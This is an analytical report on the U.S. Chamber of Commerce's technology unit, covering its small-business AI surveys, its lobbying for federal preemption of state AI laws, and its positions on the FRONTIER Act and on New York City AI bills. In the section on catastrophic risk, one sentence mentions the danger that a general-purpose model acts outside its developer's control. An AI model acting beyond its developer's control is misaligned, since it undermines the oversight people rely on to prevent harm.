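C_TEC relies on the surveys most when it argues against a patchwork of state laws. In 2025, 65% of the owners surveyed agreed with a statement that they were worried other states' differing rules on privacy, AI and technology would bring them "higher compliance and litigation costs". The Chamber reported that 65% were "worried about a patchwork of state AI laws", although the statement also covered privacy and technology laws in general. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters read to them, and in this case its wording already implied that differing laws might be expensive.

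Many owners will agree that differing state laws are a concern, but few think regulation is among their main problems. In the same survey, owners could choose up to two of the biggest challenges facing small businesses. Inflation came first with 23%, while only about 7% seem to have chosen federal, state or local regulations.

The 2025 survey did ask about specific AI rules, namely laws that would make businesses tell customers when they use AI, assess its risks, explain its effects and have a person oversee important decisions. The Chamber reported that fewer than one in three small businesses were "well prepared" to comply. The chart appears to show that 31% felt very well prepared and another 55% fairly well prepared, for a total of 86%. A year earlier, the Chamber had correctly described the 30% who gave the top answer as "very well prepared".

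Teneo then asked how such rules would affect the respondents' use of AI. A third said using AI would become more expensive. The other options were using fewer AI platforms, using AI for fewer tasks, being less likely to use it, and "none of these". An owner who thought clear rules would make customers trust AI more had no way to say so. The 2023 survey had included a question about whether AI regulations would help owners' businesses, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* from that year acknowledges that a plurality thought they would. The question does not appear in the next two reports.

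The surveys are fair evidence that many small businesses use AI, value it and feel uneasy about new rules. They don't measure what any law would cost, because they didn't ask businesses what they spend on compliance or compare states with and without AI laws. In 2025, 77% of AI users surveyed said that limiting their access to AI would hurt them, but this is weak evidence about the effects of a disclosure law, which wouldn't limit access.

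The 2025 report also urges Congress to keep Section 230, which generally protects websites from liability for what their users post, and to avoid antitrust laws aimed at the technology sector. These recommendations matter more to large technology companies than to most of the people surveyed, and the report's published questions to small businesses cover neither subject.

### The Chamber's other units

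C_TEC leads the Chamber's work on American AI policy. It runs the AI working group, created the AI Commission, produces the surveys and employs the lobbyists who specialize in AI. Several other parts of the Chamber also work on AI, and some have tools that C_TEC lacks.

- The international digital policy team deals with AI rules abroad. Abel Torres, for example, has written for the Chamber about AI governance in Indonesia. C_TEC is involved overseas too, and Crenshaw wrote the Chamber's account of its delegation to the India AI Impact Summit.
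- The Institute for Legal Reform campaigns to limit lawsuits against businesses. Its work overlaps with C_TEC's whenever an AI bill would let individuals sue.
- The Litigation Center represents business interests in court, so it can challenge a law that C_TEC's lobbying failed to stop.
- The Chamber Foundation concentrates on training and research. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, supports its AI courses, and the Foundation is working with local chambers to train 10,000 small businesses. In a second survey, of 750 owners and operators, employers who used AI tended to describe it as a tool that helps people work more efficiently, according to Fwu and Cosar (2026), in *Ipsos and U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation Survey Questionnaire*.

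The Foundation can help C_TEC without lobbying, because each business it trains might then object to limits on AI. The Chamber's Small Business Council involves owners in advocacy directly by taking them to Washington. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) describes how council members told Congress in the fall of 2026 that AI was helping them grow and had to stay accessible.

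The 2026 survey shows how these units work together. C_TEC produced it, but Bradley unveiled it, with the local chamber of commerce, in Detroit on October 2 during a six-week bus tour through 20 states. Later that month the Chamber promoted the findings at another stop, a forum in Raleigh, North Carolina, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Hosted Small Business AI Forum* (2026). The tour is part of the New Fight for Free Enterprise, the initiative that received the anonymous $100 million gift, so some of that money may have helped publicize C_TEC's research.

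## What has it asked of lawmakers on AI, and with what result?

Since 2017, C_TEC has repeatedly asked Congress to override state and local rules on new technology, first for self-driving cars and later for AI in general, but Congress has not done so for either. C_TEC has also opposed individual state AI laws. A governor, an AI company's lawsuit and the Justice Department, rather than C_TEC, stopped two of its main targets.

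### Self-driving cars and the first AI positions

The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388) would have barred states and cities from setting their own rules for the design and performance of self-driving vehicles. Day testified in the House on June 27, 2017. The House passed the bill on September 6, but the Senate never did. That October, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce described C_TEC as "deeply involved" in the legislation but did not claim credit for the House vote.

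The bill would have replaced the state rules with a requirement that manufacturers certify to federal regulators how they had dealt with safety. The moratorium on state AI laws that the Chamber backed eight years later imposed no comparable federal duties.

The Chamber's current AI principles tie regulation to how a system is used. Durbin (2026), in *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, told a House subcommittee that software for routine business analytics should not face the same rules as software used in decisions about health care, housing or jobs. Like the AI Commission, he wanted lawmakers to rely on existing laws first and write narrow rules only for the gaps. His example of a narrow rule was the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which made it a crime to distribute deepfake intimate images without consent. He also asked lawmakers to support open-source AI, voluntary standards and worker training.

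C_TEC's earlier appearances before Congress were more general. In *Trustworthy AI House SST Testimony*, Crenshaw (2022) called a House science subcommittee's hearing on managing AI's risks "timely and critical". Four months later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology published its AI Risk Management Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines of the kind the Chamber says it prefers to mandates. By October 2025, though, C_TEC wanted the framework revised, partly because states had begun citing it in legislation as a "de facto regulatory baseline".

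The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also commented on a proposed federal rule that would have required companies to report on their development of advanced AI models and computing clusters. The Commerce Department proposed it in 2024 under President Biden's AI executive order, relying on the Defense Production Act, a national security law. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finalized the rule. There is no evidence that the Chamber's comments contributed to that. The Chamber's *2026 Chamber Technology Priorities* (2026) makes the related argument that agencies should not misapply national security laws to "unrelated domestic policy issues".

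In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force published its report on AI. Crenshaw said the findings "closely align" with the Chamber's call for a risk-based, sector-specific approach (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI*, 2024). C_TEC had access to the task force's chairman, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The Chamber lists a filmed conversation that C_TEC held with him about privacy and AI. But Crenshaw did not claim that the Chamber had influenced the report, and many other groups also wanted risk-based rules.

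### The case for preemption

The Chamber's argument for a single national AI law grew out of its argument about privacy. In November 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) told House leaders that the United States needed one privacy standard "with full preemption" to keep its lead in AI, because companies had to know what they could do with data.

Richards (2025) made the fullest case in comments to the White House's science and technology office, calling differing state AI laws "a tax on Main Street businesses". States had introduced more than 1,100 AI bills that year. A company that sells across state lines must work out which laws apply to it and follow them all. A large company can hire lawyers to do this, but a small one may have to give up AI tools that would have saved it money.

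Crenshaw also made a constitutional argument in *Comments on COPPA KOSA Markup*, which addressed children's online safety bills, citing the clauses that let Congress regulate interstate commerce and that make federal law supreme. These clauses establish that Congress may override state laws, which few of the critics deny, but they don't settle whether it should.

Counting bills exaggerates the problem, since companies only have to obey the ones that pass. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group that also favors preemption, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

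Richards's main example was Colorado's SB-205, which covered the use of AI in hiring, lending, housing, health care and several other fields. He cited a forecast by the Common Sense Institute, a research group, that the law would reduce employment in the state by up to 40,000 jobs and output by nearly $7 billion. In its 2026 priorities, the Chamber warned, without giving a source for the figures, that laws in states "like Colorado and California" could cost more than $50 billion and eliminate a quarter of a million jobs.

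Even if the Colorado forecast is right, it is a reason to oppose Colorado's law but doesn't support uniform rules, because a company would face the same costs if Congress enacted that law nationwide. The forecast supports preemption only if the federal law is weaker than the state laws it replaces.

The Chamber tells lawmakers to rely on existing laws, but Richards wanted some of those laws weakened. He argued that people who claim an AI model discriminated against them should have to show intent, not merely that the model produced worse results for their group. Federal employment law allows some claims without proof of intent. Federal credit law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and Richards wanted a "safe harbor" for lenders whose AI models are too complex to provide them.

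C_TEC makes an exception for insurance, which the states have long regulated. Richards said state regulation should continue "to ensure regulatory consistency". The exception is reasonable for insurers, which already have systems for dealing with state regulators. Insurers such as Allstate and State Farm have also helped lead C_TEC's working groups. A retailer that operates in all 50 states could argue that the same reasoning applies to it.

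### The moratorium and the state laws

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into their budget bill. On June 9, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) sent the Senate a coalition letter supporting the moratorium. State and local chambers signed it, including the Greater Omaha Chamber and the Yancey County Chamber of Commerce in North Carolina. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate and favored a "light touch" on AI. The Chamber has hosted him at a discussion of AI with business owners.

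On July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium, and Cruz voted with the majority. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* attributes the result to a backlash from consumer groups and from state attorneys general and lawmakers of both parties. House Republicans then tried to add the moratorium to the annual defense bill, but that also failed.

The critics' main objection was that the moratorium would remove state protections before Congress had written any. In *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, the consumer group Public Citizen made its case to a House subcommittee holding a hearing on AI regulation. StateScoop reported that Neil Richards, a law professor (not the C_TEC lobbyist), told another House hearing that AI was certain to cause harm but it was unclear how, so states needed to be able to adapt. A witness on the other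 side said one state's rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on the rest of the country.

The Chamber's witness at the first of those hearings was Sean Heather, listed in the U.S. House record as senior vice president for international regulatory affairs and antitrust. C_TEC therefore does not always speak for the Chamber on AI in Congress.

The president gave the Chamber part of what the Senate had refused. On December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he made some federal broadband money unavailable to states with "onerous" ones. Crenshaw praised the order the same day, but asked Congress for a federal framework to make the policy permanent (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Applauds Efforts to Address Patchwork State AI Regulations*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal state laws, and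 the next president can withdraw it. When the White House sent Congress its own outline for a national law in March 2026, Bradley welcomed it on the Chamber's behalf (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI*, 2026).

The order soon had an effect in Colorado. Elon Musk's company X.AI sued the state on April 9, 2026, to block SB-205, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The state's attorney general agreed that day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked it within three days. By June, Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expected the governor to sign a narrower replacement. C_TEC had campaigned against the law, but Jung credits the lawsuit and the task force.

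C_TEC also got the result it wanted in Virginia. In February 2025, Crenshaw (2025) asked Governor Glenn Youngkin to veto HB 2094, a bill on high-risk uses of AI, because compliance costs would put small businesses at a disadvantage. Youngkin vetoed it in March. As a Republican and former private equity executive, he might well have vetoed it anyway, and no source credits the letter. Still, Crenshaw and Richards had registered to lobby in Virginia on AI five months before the veto, so this is the most likely case of C_TEC affecting an outcome.

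### The Great American AI Act and its successors

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In exchange, AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

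Other business groups responded quickly. NetChoice, which represents internet companies, praised the draft the day it came out but objected to the proposed audits. TechNet, a network of technology executives, said the draft should help Congress agree on national rules. The Chamber appears to have published nothing about it. On June 30, Durbin asked a subcommittee of the House committee that handles technology for "a balanced national framework" on AI. He endorsed or praised several bills by name, on subjects from privacy to robotics, but did not mention the one draft that would have created such a framework.

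The draft may have offered the Chamber too little. It would have left state laws on the *use* of AI in place, including most of what C_TEC disliked in Colorado. A hospital or retailer would have gained almost nothing from the preemption, while the largest developers would have accepted audits and fines to get it. The Chamber has both kinds of member, so it had good reason to stay quiet, although it has not given its reason.

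State lawmakers, union leaders and advocacy groups opposed the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, published a letter from state lawmakers who said the draft would "tie the hands of lawmakers" while the technology was changing fast. The leaders of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave it a "hard no" and called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Public Citizen's J.B. Branch said the new rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. Check My Ads, a group that campaigns on online advertising, argued that preemption could work even without court victories, by making state laws too expensive for states to defend.

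C_TEC has not answered these groups by name, but its statements respond to most of them. Its reply to state officials is that general laws against fraud and discrimination would still protect people. They would for many harms, but they would protect people less if Congress also adopted the changes to discrimination law that Richards wanted. The Chamber offers workers training and its survey findings on job growth, but neither addresses the unions' complaint about the power of AI companies.

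Branch's point about enforcement is harder for C_TEC to answer. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on AI Markup* (2026), Crenshaw told the Senate Commerce Committee that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general should enforce online safety laws, and that individuals should not be able to sue. If people can't sue, they depend entirely on those agencies having enough staff to bring cases.

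Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. They limited its preemption to the catastrophic risks it covers, which persuaded the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the draft, to support the bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases. The Chamber is not among the supporters quoted in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying*. In November, Trahan proposed also letting states keep any law more protective than the federal one. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows the bill still in committee.

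"The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes two more proposals that would leave stronger state laws in place. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. No Chamber statement on either proposal, or on the FRONTIER Act, has come to light. All three would let states add to the federal rules, so a company could still face different requirements in different states, which C_TEC has spent years trying to prevent.

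### The New York City bills

C_TEC was more specific about ten AI bills before the New York City Council. In written testimony for the Council's October 5, 2026 hearing, Tomkowitz commented individually on seven of them.

| Introduction | Subject | C_TEC's response |
|---|---|---|
| 2602 | Third-party validation before an AI system may be marketed, sold or deployed | Opposed as drafted. Cover only high-risk uses, and require risk assessments and documentation instead of approval |
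| 2599 and 2603 | Chatbots and disclosure | Supported transparency and privacy, but said the bills could cover ordinary customer service tools |
| 2600 and 2605 | Private right of action and whistleblower bounties | Opposed |
| 2601 and 504 | AI incident reports and deceptive deepfakes | Supported the aims, but wanted time to verify incidents and narrowly written deepfake rules |

Tomkowitz did not discuss Introductions 2604, 2606 and 161 separately. He expressed general support for emergency planning and for protecting employees and contractors from retaliation when they report public safety concerns in good faith. He feared that private lawsuits and bounties paid to people who report concerns would encourage "speculative litigation" without making AI safer.

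Tomkowitz's objection to Introduction 2602 is the most persuasive. If the bill really doesn't distinguish between levels of risk, a shop's scheduling software might need the same outside validation as a system that screens patients. But he also wanted to drop mandatory approval for high-risk systems and let companies assess and document the risks themselves. That would remove the independent check, which is the point of the bill. The same objection would presumably apply to the MONITOR Act.

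He also suggested that the Council consider whether it needed the bills, since New York State had recently enacted the RAISE Act. According to the New York State Senate, that law requires the largest AI companies to write safety protocols for severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a bioweapon. It therefore covers little of the city bills' provisions on chatbots, deepfakes or everyday business software.

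The Chamber seems to have taken no public position on the RAISE Act before it passed. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition letter against the bill, lists NetChoice, CCIA and Chamber of Progress (a separate technology group), but not the U.S. Chamber. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on December 19, 2025 (New York Law Journal, 2025). Eight days earlier, Crenshaw had applauded Trump's order against state AI laws. In its priorities for 2026, the Chamber asked Congress to stop states from "enacting sweeping AI laws".

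A group can oppose state laws in general and still ask a city not to add to an existing state law. But if the Council passed no law of its own because of the RAISE Act, and Congress then overrode the Act, as the Chamber's priorities could allow, New Yorkers would have neither a state law nor a city one. No source so far reports that the Council changed a bill because of the testimony.

### Catastrophic risk

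The Great American AI Act draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. C_TEC and the Chamber have said very little about such risks. Durbin spoke of "significant risks" from AI but named none on that scale. Tomkowitz came closer when he said that ordinary business software does not pose the same risks as "frontier or high-impact AI systems", meaning the most advanced models and those used for important decisions. He was arguing for exempting the ordinary software, and did not say what rules the advanced models should face.

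The Chamber's principle of regulating AI by its intended use is little help with general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. The principle works for a program that screens job applicants, because lawmakers can write rules for hiring. With a general-purpose model, the danger is that someone will use it for an attack its developer never intended, or that it will act outside its developer's control. The RAISE and FRONTIER Acts address these dangers by regulating the companies that build the most powerful models, whatever their customers do with them. The FRONTIER Act applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Richards had asked the White House in 2025 to study foreign rules with thresholds based on computing power or model size, because he thought they could discriminate against American companies.

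In the same comments, he recommended that the administration formally end the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the Biden White House in 2023, saying their status had become unclear. Those commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. But he also asked for a narrow exemption from criminal law so that safety testers could check whether models will produce child sexual abuse material.
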